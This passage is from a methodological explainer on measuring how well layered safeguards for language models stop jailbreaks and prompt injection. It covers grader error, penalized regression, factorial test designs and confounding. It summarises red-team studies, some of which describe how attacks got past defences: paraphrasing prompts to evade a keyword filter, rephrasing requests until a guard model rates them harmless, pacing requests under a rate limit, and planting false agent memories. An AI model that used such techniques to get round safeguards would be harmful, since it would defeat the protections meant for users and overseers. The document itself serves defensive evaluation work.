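When breaches are rare, people can check every flagged answer. In the example with the retrained model, 10,000 attempts would produce 288 flags, and removing the 198 false alarms leaves 90 breaches, or 0.9%. If the testers also correct the old model's results for false alarms, perhaps by checking a sample, its rate becomes 45% and the fiftyfold reduction reappears. In one test in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), the automated grader flagged only 65 answers, so people checked them all, and the measured attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

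Checking flags matters even more when a behavior counts as breached if any of several tries succeeds, because more tries produce more false alarms as well as more real breaches. Schwinn and colleagues describe a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after they corrected for false alarms.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

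true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For the retrained model this gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors at low rates, because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the developer estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the result would be 0.4%, and at 3% it would be negative.

Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates themselves. Suppose people label 500 answers as non-breaches, and the grader had flagged ten of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the corrected breach rate is 1%, its standard error is then at least 0.7 points, however many attacks the testers run. Reducing this to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 labelled non-breaches. Lee and colleagues suggest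 starting with about ten labelled breaches and ten labelled non-breaches, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever error rate adds more uncertainty, which for a strong stack is almost always the false-alarm rate.

The same correction can go inside the regression. The logistic equation still predicts the true probability of a breach, p, but the fit compares the recorded labels with

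f + (1 − f − m) × p

where f is the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. If they vary between configurations, each configuration needs its own f and m. Geneticists use a related correction, Duffy's method, which adjusts a log-odds coefficient and its variance after an ordinary fit. *Large scale meta-analysis characterizes genetic architecture for common psoriasis associated variants* applies it to data from the testing company 23andMe, in which about 6% of people counted as psoriasis cases. The study assumed a false-alarm rate of 3.9% and no misses, which implies that nearly two thirds of those cases were false.

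Biroli tried estimating the false-alarm rate from the attack results by adding it to the model as an unknown. The best fit for the more lenient grader was about 0.3%. But in the human audit, false alarms made up about 1.4% of all answers to the 20 requests that were hardest to breach, so using one rate for all requests was too simple. A stack's strongest configurations may have the same problem, since their few recorded breaches are the ones most likely to be false.

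### Refitting under each grader

An analyst who cannot settle which grader is right can fit the regression once with each grader's labels and compare the results. Biroli did this with both graders and with a third set of labels that counted a breach only when both agreed. The fitted constants changed a great deal, but the model predicted the results of much longer attacks well with all three sets. Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the grader's labels with human labels wherever these were available. Breach rates rose by 0 to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. These increases are smaller than the guard model's advantage but can be as large as most of the differences among the other safeguards.

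The comparison that matters for a stack is whether different graders rank its components in the same order. If an input filter beats an output classifier under one grader and loses to it under another, the next step is to have people read the answers on which the graders disagree, because running more attacks would not resolve the disagreement.

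## Components that are always deployed together

Even perfectly labeled attack results cannot show how much each of two components contributes if the developer always switches them on and off together. Suppose a company ships two input filters, A and B, as one package, so every configuration has both or neither. A regression finds that the log-odds of a breach are 3 lower with the package on. More attempts on the same configurations would measure this joint effect more precisely, but they could not divide it between the filters, because the model's predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients. Coefficients of −3 and 0 fit every attempt exactly as well as −1.5 and −1.5, or −5 and +2, in which case filter B would make breaches more likely.

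### How ridge and lasso divide a joint effect

Software that uses a penalty will report two coefficients anyway. The ridge penalty depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 9 for −3 and 0 but 4.5 for −1.5 and −1.5. Both pairs fit equally well, so ridge regression favors the pair with the smaller sum. With a light penalty, it gives each filter a coefficient of about −1.5, even if filter B has a bug and has never blocked anything.

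The lasso penalty depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 3 for both pairs and for every other split in which neither coefficient is positive. The split therefore depends on how the software searches for a solution. A common algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero and updates them one at a time. If filter A's column comes before filter B's, A gets the whole effect, and swapping the columns gives it to B instead.

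Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, prefer ridge for this reason. Two central defenders may play nearly every minute of a season together, and ridge gives each of k identical columns 1/k of their joint effect. They call it "intuitively correct" to say that such players contribute equally. An equal split is a reasonable guess if nothing else is known about the two players, but it isn't a finding, because the results would look the same if one defender were excellent and the other dreadful.

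The equal split has little to do with evidence, since it changes with how the components are logged. If the developer starts logging filter B as two modules, ridge gives each of the three identical columns a coefficient of about −1. Filter B's total goes from −1.5 to −2 although the defenses haven't changed. A different prior also changes the split. Suppose an earlier test of filter A alone gave a coefficient of −2.2, and the analyst shrinks A toward that value and B toward zero. Ridge then divides the remaining −0.8 equally, which gives −2.6 for A and −0.4 for B. These estimates are probably better, but the improvement comes entirely from the earlier test.

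A variant called the group lasso keeps or drops a whole group at once, so it at least avoids choosing one component over another. Within a group, it behaves like ridge. Bajons and Hornik (2024), in *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players*, applied it to 53,233 spells of possession, of which 1.3% ended in a goal. The ordinary lasso sets most players to zero, which they consider a poor basis for ratings. The group lasso would correctly treat the two filters as a unit, then split the −3 equally between them, as ridge does.

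### When two components are almost inseparable

Real deployments usually contain a few exceptions, such as an outage that takes down one filter for an hour. Ridge then uses some of the evidence about which filter works and discards the rest. The arithmetic is simplest in linear regression with two standardized columns, meaning that the analyst has rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let n be the number of rows, r the correlation between the columns and λ the ridge penalty. On average, ridge keeps these fractions of the true values:

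difference between the coefficients: n(1 − r) / [n(1 − r) + λ]

sum of the coefficients: n(1 + r) / [n(1 + r) + λ]

With n = 1,000, r = 0.98 and λ = 20, ridge keeps 1,980/2,000, or 0.99, of the joint effect (the sum of the two coefficients) and 20/40, or 0.50, of their difference. If the true coefficients are −3 and 0, their sum and their difference are both −3. Ridge reduces the sum to −2.97 and the difference to −1.5, which makes the estimates about −2.2 and −0.7, so the filter with no effect gets about a quarter of the credit.

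If two filters are each on in half of the attempts, a correlation of 0.98 means that their settings differ in only 10 attempts out of 1,000. Only those 10 attempts provide evidence about which filter works. Least squares would estimate the difference between the filters' effects correctly on average, but with a standard error about ten times that of the sum of their effects.

The problem is worse in logistic regression when breaches are rare, because each attempt has a weight of roughly p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a breach. At a breach rate of 1%, a thousand attempts count about as much as ten rows of the linear regression. Even a λ of 1 would then keep only a sixth of the difference but 95% of the sum.

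### Finding the problem before reading the coefficients

An analyst can check for inseparable components before running any attacks by computing the rank of the table of configurations. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If filters A and B are always deployed together, their columns are identical, so a table with those two columns and a constant has rank 2 instead of 3, and at least one coefficient is arbitrary.

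The rank also reveals less obvious cases. Suppose every configuration has exactly one of two filters, C or D. Their columns always add up to the constant column of 1s, so the data identify only the difference between the filters' effects. If C lowers the log-odds of a breach by 1 more than D does, a light ridge penalty with an unpenalized constant gives C a coefficient of about −0.5 and D about +0.5. D then appears to cause breaches, even though it might stop nine attacks in ten.

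When components are almost always deployed together, the usual measure of their overlap is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one column's variation that the other columns predict. With two columns and a correlation of 0.98, the factor is about 25, which makes the standard error of each coefficient five times what it would be for uncorrelated columns. Many analysts start to worry at a factor of 5 or 10. However, the standard factor doesn't depend on the outcomes. If the only configurations with one filter but not the other have no breaches, the factor can be low even though the results provide almost no evidence about which filter works.

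Another check is to plot the estimates against λ. Macdonald did this for hockey players and found that the penalty could reverse the ranking of two players. One player might be rated one goal per 60 minutes better than another with no penalty, but half a goal worse at a λ of 0.5. The table shows the average estimates for the two filters in the linear example, where only filter A works.

| λ | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
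|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| 20 | −2.2 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| 200 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 |

Individual estimates that move a lot while their sum barely changes are a sign of collinearity. In the worst case, when the filters are always deployed together, the plot doesn't show this sign. Both estimates stay close to −1.5 at every small λ, so they look stable even though the data cannot separate the two filters' effects. The analyst should therefore check the rank of the design matrix before relying on the plot.

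### Reporting the joint effect

The remedy for a package is to replace its columns with a single column and report one coefficient, here −3 for "filters A and B together", with a confidence interval. This loses no information in the data. *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (2018) shows that least squares can estimate an average of the coefficients extremely accurately even when it cannot estimate any of them individually. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, the estimated average has about half the variance it would have with uncorrelated columns. *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (2017) calls such combinations group effects.

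A developer can use a joint effect to decide whether to keep the package, but not whether to stop paying for filter B. That decision requires testing at least one configuration with A on and B off. A few hundred attempts on it would be more useful than any number of attempts on the existing configurations.

### Removing one component at a time

The smallest test plan that separates the effects of k components uses k + 1 configurations: the full stack, and the stack with each component removed in turn.

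However, a removal effect of zero is hard to interpret. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) uses paired tests of this kind on COBRA, a defense for AI agents that operate a computer. Every attack runs once against the full defense and once with the targeted component disabled. In four groups of attacks, disabling the component let every attack succeed. In the others, the success rate was 55% to 80% because another check still blocked some attempts. According to the paper, if the rate doesn't change, the test cannot isolate the component's effect, since another defense or the model's own refusals may be blocking the attacks.

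Adding layers in a fixed order has a similar weakness. *MutMem* (2026) tests a defense for AI agents' stored memories against false records that attackers planted for 100 targets. Without the defense, the agent retrieved a planted record for 94 targets. Adding a layer of signed labels reduced that number to zero. The next layer changed nothing, and the last, which withholds suspicious records, never had anything to withhold, so the paper doesn't estimate how well the last layer works.

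In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clear case where removing one layer at a time fails as a way to assign credit. Their defense protects tool-using AI agents with three layers. A path layer cuts routes by which untrusted text or secrets could reach a harmful action, an authority layer checks each action against what the user authorized, and a boundary layer mainly prevents needless refusals. They tested all eight combinations of these layers on the same 1,167 cases. The table gives the results for two sets of attacks, AgentDojo and PASB, and the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

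| Layers on | AgentDojo attack success | PASB attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% |
| Path | 0% | 31.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority | 0% | 0% | 64.6% |
| Boundary | 33.3% | 41.4% | 76.8% |
| Path and authority | 0% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Path and boundary | 0% | 39.7% | 13.6% |
| Authority and boundary | 0% | 0% | 66.2% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 67.2% |

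On AgentDojo, removing any one of the three layers from the full stack leaves attack success at zero, so testing only single removals would make all three look dispensable. Removing both the path and authority layers raises attack success to 33.3%. These two layers differ on the PASB attacks, which only the authority layer stops completely. They also differ on ordinary tasks, most of which the agent can't complete when the path layer is used on its own.

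The evidence is limited to one model and one run, with 198 cases from AgentDojo and 58 from PASB. Two other sets of attacks never succeeded even with no defense on, so they could not be used to credit any layer. The authority switch also turns on four parts of the software at once, and Li and colleagues say their estimate measures the combined effect of all four.

### Testing every combination

A test of all 2^k configurations, like the one in *PACE*, is a full factorial design. Each component is on in half of the configurations and off in the other half, and every other component is on equally often in both halves. If each configuration gets the same number of attempts, the columns recording which components are on are uncorrelated, so ridge regression doesn't have to split credit between correlated components. A component's main effect is the average outcome with it on minus the average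 with it off. Assigning attack prompts to configurations at random, or running every prompt against every configuration, also guards against confounding from differences between prompts.

A factorial test uses its attempts efficiently. Suppose a tester has 800 attempts for three removable components. Removing one component at a time divides the attempts among four configurations, so the tester estimates each component's effect by comparing 200 attempts with 200 others. A factorial test divides them among eight configurations but uses every attempt to estimate every main effect, so each estimate compares 400 attempts with 400 others. This roughly halves the variance, and the tester can also estimate interactions.

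These advantages are weaker for strong stacks. When the breach rate is 1%, an attempt gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about log-odds as when it is 50%, so the estimates depend mostly on the weakly defended configurations. Adaptive attacks also take more work, because the attacker must start again against each configuration. Full factorials are rare, perhaps for these reasons. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defenses and list only one as tested with every subset of its layers.

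With three removable components, eight configurations are manageable. With the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked, a full factorial needs 128.

### Testing a chosen fraction

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced subset of the configurations. This causes aliasing, where two effects have the same column in the design matrix and the analyst can estimate only their combination. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes aliasing as linear dependence, so it is the same problem as the two-filter package, except that the tester chooses which effects to make inseparable.

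In the earlier stack with a bare breach rate of 0.50, for example, half of the eight configurations are enough to estimate all three main effects.

| System prompt | Input filter | Output classifier | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 0.40 |
| Off | On | Off | 0.10 |
| Off | Off | On | 0.125 |
| On | On | On | 0.02 |

If we write +1 for on and −1 for off, the prompt's column is the product of the filter's and the classifier's columns, so the estimate for the prompt includes any interaction between the filter and the classifier. The two don't interact on the logarithmic scale, and averaging the logarithms gives the correct estimate for the prompt, −0.22. In percentage points, they overlap heavily. The average breach rate is 0.21 with the prompt on and 0.1125 with it off, so the prompt appears to raise the breach rate by almost ten points, even though it prevents a fifth of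 breaches in every configuration.

The same thing happens with the AgentDojo results. A tester who ran only each layer alone and all three together would conclude that the boundary layer raises attack success by 16.7 points. Using the results from all eight configurations, the tester would instead find that it lowers attack success by 1.0 point. The 17.7-point difference between these estimates is the overlap between the path and authority layers. Logarithms do not help here because three of the four rates are zero.

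Larger designs can keep main effects separate from pairwise interactions. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) tested five changes to the training of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The fifth change was always set to the product of the other four. Each main effect is then inseparable only from a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only from a three-way one. Statisticians call this a resolution V design. The paper still used it only for main effects and left interactions to a follow-up experiment.

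*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) also ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a language model, but ran each twice with different random seeds. The largest gains mostly added up, and some smaller interactions appeared in both runs. Repeating the runs shows that an effect is not noise, but cannot show which of two aliased effects is responsible.

For seven removable safeguards, a tester could choose among these plans.

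| Plan | Configurations | What the estimate for a component includes |
|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 8 | Its interactions with everything left on |
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | A third of each interaction between two other components, added or subtracted |
| One eighth of the full factorial | 16 | Some three-way interactions; pairwise interactions also mix with one another |
| Half of the full factorial | 64 | Only the six-way interaction of the others |
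| Full factorial | 128 | Its main effect only |

Plackett–Burman designs need the fewest configurations of the balanced plans, with 12 handling up to 11 components. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes a metallurgical process with eight factors, which the original researchers studied in 12 runs. Estimating the eight main effects and all 28 pairwise interactions takes 64 runs with a resolution V design, or 37 with a computer-optimized design.

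Using 12 runs makes sense if interactions are small, but that is doubtful for safeguards that stop many of the same attacks. If two of the components overlapped as much as the path and authority layers do on AgentDojo, this would shift the estimate for every other component by about six points. A safer approach is to screen the components first, then test every combination of those that appear to matter. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) describes an experiment that used a Plackett–Burman design to find the factors that mattered, then a full factorial on three of them.

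Whichever fraction a tester chooses, they should publish the list of aliased effects before the results. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a clinical example, the ENACT trial, which randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to feedback reports. Each three-way interaction was inseparable from another, so the trial's analysis specified in advance which half of them to include.

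### The OWASP defense-lattice study

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used only four configurations to try to match families of defenses to threats. The threats are five of the ten security risks for language-model applications on a widely used list published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

The first configuration had no defenses. The second had only a refusal filter, which rejected requests matching any of eight text patterns. The third had only budget controls, which capped answer length, allowed a single model and limited each internet address to five requests a second. The full stack had the refusal filter, the budget controls, a login requirement for the list of available tools and a scrubber that removed credentials and personal data. Maiorano calls the arrangement a lattice because the refusal-only and budget-only configurations are alternatives,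 not successive steps.

An automated scanner sent 17 attack probes to each configuration and counted findings, meaning pieces of evidence that a vulnerable behavior had occurred. One probe could produce several findings. The counts were identical across ten repetitions.

| Threat | No defenses | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
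| Excessive agency (tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System-prompt leaks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano credits the refusal filter with closing jailbreaks and system-prompt leaks, the budget controls with closing sensitive disclosure and unbounded consumption, and the full stack with closing excessive agency. The counts support only part of this. The budget controls also reduced jailbreaks and prompt leaks to zero, although they don't detect either. The scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address, so the rate limit rejected many of them. Of the 34 findings that disappeared with budget controls, 24 were for threats those controls were not meant to address. An attacker who waited a second between requests would probably have reproduced most of them.

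The six findings for excessive agency disappeared only when Maiorano added the login requirement and the scrubber together, on top of all the other defenses, so the results don't show which of the two controls was responsible or whether stopping the threat requires the full stack. The login requirement alone was very likely enough, because the probes checked whether the list of tools was open to anyone. This is an inference from how the controls work, not from the counts.

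A second experiment tested whether the refusal filter still worked when attacks were reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each of 60 attack prompts in five ways, avoiding the original trigger words. The filter had blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks but blocked only 5 of their 100 paraphrases. It had blocked 2 of 8 original prompt leaks but none of their 40 paraphrases. The low starting rate matters more than the drop, because the same filter had eliminated every jailbreak finding in the first experiment, yet it stopped only a fifth of the jailbreaks in a somewhat larger collection before any rewording.

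Maiorano also concludes that budget controls resist paraphrasing. When the scanner ran at full speed, the rate limit made these controls look almost perfect, with at least 98% of requests blocked. Once the scanner slowed down enough to stay under the limit, they blocked none of the original or paraphrased requests, so paraphrasing had no protection to weaken.

The defenses in three of the four configurations, and the undefended baseline, ran on stubs, small programs that return canned responses in place of a language model. The paraphrase test added one real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full stack, and its block rates were identical to those of the refusal filter alone. Maiorano interprets this as showing no measurable contribution from the model's safety training on these prompts, but notes that isolating that contribution would require a test without the filter. Even this limited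 interpretation is uncertain, because the scoring counted a refusal only if it contained a particular phrase from the filter's canned reply and may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

Maiorano acknowledges that the study also cannot separate interactions from additive effects, and proposes a full factorial as the remedy, with fractional or Plackett–Burman designs for larger numbers of defenses. One more configuration, with the refusal filter and budget controls but neither of the extra controls, would have completed a factorial for those two families. Treating the login requirement and the scrubber as separate components would bring the total to 16 configurations. At the study's pace of about 90 seconds per run, running all 16 once would take about 24 minutes.

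## Why deployed configurations mislead

Developers choose the defenses for each product according to the attacks they expect, so a regression on production logs can credit or blame a component for results that are due to differences in the attackers. Factorial tests are therefore still useful even when a developer has a year of logs covering many configurations and perhaps millions of attempts, with occasional outages separating components that normally run together.

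The same problem arises in basketball, where Zhou and Guan (2026) warn in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* that averaging the results when a team took some action does not generally give the action's effect. Coaches act on information that is missing from the data and may also be related to the result.

### How defenses and attacks come to vary together

Riskier products get stricter filters and more determined attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company gave Fable 5 broader classifiers because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also expects attackers to be motivated to get around these classifiers, because many of them would find those abilities valuable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which led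 OpenAI to strengthen the model's protections.

Access rules can also make breach counts misleading. Mythos is open only to vetted users, so nearly all malicious users are on Fable. Fable could therefore have more breaches than Mythos even if its extra classifiers stopped most attacks.

Components also change along with model versions. For the same release, OpenAI trained Astra to respect security boundaries, made it harder to talk out of its safeguards and deployed automated checks on its responses. Comparing breach rates before and after that release cannot separate the effects of these changes. When Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it retuned the cybersecurity classifiers to block fewer harmless requests, and it now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It kept the biology safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. Biology therefore allows a cleaner comparison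 of the two models, provided the Fable 5 data come from a period with the same settings, because Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August.

Turning one component on or off sometimes changes another. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers flag, so a classifier's coefficient includes the difference between the two models.

Outsiders may not know which components are active. In the first version of its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, and said they would "not be visible to the user". Two days later, Anthropic changed them so that an Opus model handles the flagged requests. An outside tester would probably have attributed the weaker answers from the first two days to the base model, then pooled them with later answers under the same model name.

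Testers can avoid hidden moderation by running open-weight models on their own machines, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) did with six models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. However, such results don't measure any commercial stack.

### A classifier that works and looks harmful

Suppose an output classifier cuts the breach rate from 10% to 4% for weak attacks and from 60% to 24% for strong ones, stopping 60% of breaches in both cases. The developer uses it mainly on a product that attracts strong attacks.

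| Classifier | Attack | Attempts | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Weak | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Off | Strong | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Off | All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| On | Weak | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| On | Strong | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| On | All | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

The pooled breach rate is 15% without the classifier and 22% with it, so the classifier appears to cause breaches. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because strong attacks make up 90% of the attempts with the classifier but 10% of those without it.

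A logistic regression that includes the classifier but not attack strength gives the classifier a coefficient of +0.47, with a standard error of 0.12. By the usual test, the classifier's apparent harm is highly significant, and more logs of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Adding attack strength to the regression changes the coefficient to −1.49.

### Why a ridge penalty does not help

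A ridge penalty shrinks the classifier's coefficient of +0.47 toward zero but never makes it negative. The penalty cannot show that the classifier works, because the data contain no information about attack strength.

The penalty can also distort a regression that includes attack strength. Many analysts penalize all coefficients equally, including those of control terms, which are in the model only to absorb the influence of other factors. The table shows how the classifier's coefficient in the example changes when a penalty of strength κ applies only to the attack-strength term.

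| κ | Coefficient of the classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.49 |
| 1 | −1.40 |
| 10 | −0.90 |
| 80 | 0.00 |
| No limit | +0.47 |

The classifier and the strong attacks mostly appear together, so the regression can attribute the extra breaches to either. Penalizing the attack-strength term shifts the blame to the classifier. A κ of 80 is a heavy penalty for 2,000 attempts, but a κ of 8 would cause the same error with 200 attempts in the same proportions. A regression on real logs may need separate terms for dozens of attack families, products and weeks, many with few attempts behind them.

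Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, named this problem "regularization-induced confounding" and derived the bias for linear regression. With one control term, standardized columns and a penalty λ on the control only, it works out at

r × β × λ / [n(1 − r²) + λ]

where β is the control's true effect, r is its correlation with the component and n is the number of rows. The component's own effect does not appear in the formula, so a useless filter and an excellent one get the same bias. The bias grows as r approaches 1, which is when the analyst most needs the control.

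Hahn and colleagues also simulated the problem. In one test, the true effect was 0.1 and one control variable had a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment. Least squares was off by 0.001 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Shrinking the controls' coefficients raised the average error to 0.048, almost half the effect, and only 35% of the intervals contained the true value. The intervals were also less than half as wide, which made the worse estimate look more precise. These simulations used a form of shrinkage other than ridge, but Hahn and colleagues report the same basic conclusions with ridge.

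Their remedy is a second regression, which predicts the treatment from the controls. The analyst then estimates the treatment's effect using only the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. In the same test, this reduced the average error to 0.002 and restored the intervals. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) similarly recommends estimating each case's probability of getting the treatment and adding it as a control. For a stack, this would be the chance that an attempt meets the output classifier, given the product, the date, the type of account and the attack family. This probability should enter the regression without a penalty.

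The extra step matters most for control variables that strongly predict which defense an attempt meets but only weakly predict a breach. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) points out that shrinking such variables heavily can bias the estimate even when the model is otherwise correct. A term for the product line could easily be one of these variables.

The penalty on behavior terms should be reconsidered for the same reason. It is fairly safe if testers try every behavior equally often under every configuration, because behavior is then uncorrelated with the components. In production logs the two are correlated, since a chemistry product and a coding product receive different requests and use different filters. With the penalty, part of the difference between behaviors then ends up in the components' coefficients.

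### How much depends on the behavior

The August 2026 study by Alotaibi and Ahmed measures how large some of these influences are. They tested seven safeguards on two small open models from 2023. Vicuna-7B, the main target, refuses few disguised requests, while Llama-2-7B refuses far more. They chose the weaker model because two safeguards cannot show a shared weakness if neither ever fails.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 behaviors and two families of attack. In one, an automated search assembles prompts from stock sentences, and in the other, a language model rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Both families had information about which safeguard was in place and searched for prompts that would get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times from independent random starting points, for 300 attempts per safeguard and attack family. They also ran the searches against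 each model without a safeguard.

In their mixed model for Vicuna under the first attack family, the behavior terms had a standard deviation of 2.73 in log-odds, so a behavior one standard deviation easier than average has about 15 times the odds of a breach. The share of the variance that comes from behavior is

2.73² / (2.73² + 3.29) = 69%

where 3.29 is the variance of the random part of any logistic model. The share was 50% on Llama-2 and 39% on Vicuna under the second attack family, so it is not a constant that other testers can borrow.

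Differences this large can hide the effect of a weak component. Voting over altered copies of a prompt cut Vicuna's breach rate from 0.74 to 0.65. By a rough calculation, testing the model without safeguards on behaviors about a third of a standard deviation harder would lower its breach rate as much.

The behavior being tested can also make safeguards appear to share weaknesses. For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the lists of behaviors for which the attack succeeded. A correlation of 1 would mean that exactly the same behaviors got past both safeguards, and 0 would mean no association. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. An engineer who saw only those figures might conclude that the safeguards were near duplicates and drop one.

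Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Five pairs of safeguards were above that level, but by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. So no pair clearly exceeded the correlation that the attack produces by breaching the same easy behaviors twice. Adjusting for how often each behavior was breached on the model with no safeguard lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.59 to 0.17. The experiment gives no reason to blame the safeguards' designs for the overlap, though it doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently.

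Two runs without a safeguard were too few to give a reliable baseline on Llama-2. Their correlation was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. But a third run had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.17 with the first two, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded the average of the three correlations. The undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviors, so a few chance successes changed the correlation a lot.

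Pratap and colleagues tested each of six models once without a defense and once with each of several defenses. One filter, which looks for improbable text, never flagged a prompt, yet the breach rate of Google's Gemma model was 5% with the filter and zero without it. A filter that flags nothing cannot make a model answer, so something else must have differed between the runs. A second undefended run would have shown how large such differences normally are.

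### Attacks that change with the defense

A component's coefficient also depends on the mix of attacks. The improbable-text filter described earlier stopped every prompt with a machine-made suffix and none of the fluent ones, so its average effect in production would depend almost entirely on how common each kind of attack is.

The guard model looked much more dependable, since it blocked at least 96% of the prompts in each of those two tests. It cut Vicuna's breach rate from 0.74 to 0.03 under the first attack family, but the rate with the guard was 0.19 under the second. The second family tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behavior, compared with 720 for the first, so a bigger search budget cannot explain its better results. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute its success to prompts that rephrase the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless.

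They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of attempts in the second family failed against it. That figure overstates the guard's effect, because 78% of the attempts failed with no safeguard. In log-odds, the guard contributed −4.52 against the first family and about −0.2 against the second, and the second value could easily be zero.

When attackers adapt, comparing two configurations also means comparing two sets of prompts. On Llama-2, the search against the bare model reached a breach rate of 0.15, while the search against the vote over altered copies reached 0.50. The rate was more than three times as high with the vote, but the prompts also differed. To separate the two effects, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the final prompts from each search with and without the vote. They did the same on Vicuna.

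| Model | Prompts | Breach rate without the vote | Breach rate with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | A separate search for each | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 | Found against the bare model | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2 | Found against the vote | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna | A separate search for each | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Vicuna | Found against the bare model | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna | Found against the vote | 0.74 | 0.60 |

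Most of the vote's apparent harm on Llama-2 came from differences between the prompts used with and without it. The prompts found by attacking the vote also breached the bare model at a rate of 0.42, much more often than the prompts found by attacking the bare model itself, so that first search had missed the best attacks available. On identical prompts, the vote raised the breach rate by 2 or 11 points, and even the larger increase could be chance (p = 0.09). On Vicuna, the vote helps, and separate searches understate how much. The identical-prompt results come from a single run, so the smaller differences need caution.

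Testing every configuration on the same fixed set of prompts shows what a component would do to those particular attacks, which is a fair guide to its effect on the day it goes live or on people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Searching for new attacks against each configuration shows how well a determined attacker can do after learning to work around the defense. A component that does well against the fixed prompts and badly against the re-optimized attacks can still be worth keeping if most of the product's attackers never adapt. Someone deciding whether the stack can protect against a capable terrorist group needs the results from re-optimized attacks.

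Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined by a population of harmful requests, a rule for success and the conditions of the attack, including whether the attacker built the prompts against the system under test or a different one. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. Otherwise, Chouldechova and colleagues argue, comparing the rates is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

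The attacker's effort is one of those conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one, so the scores are weak evidence of which method is better. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test has a much milder version of this imbalance. Each search against a safeguard continued from the prompts that had worked best on the bare model, so the safeguards faced more searching than the bare model did. This may be why the breach rate was slightly higher with the system prompt urging refusal (0.75) than without it (0.74).

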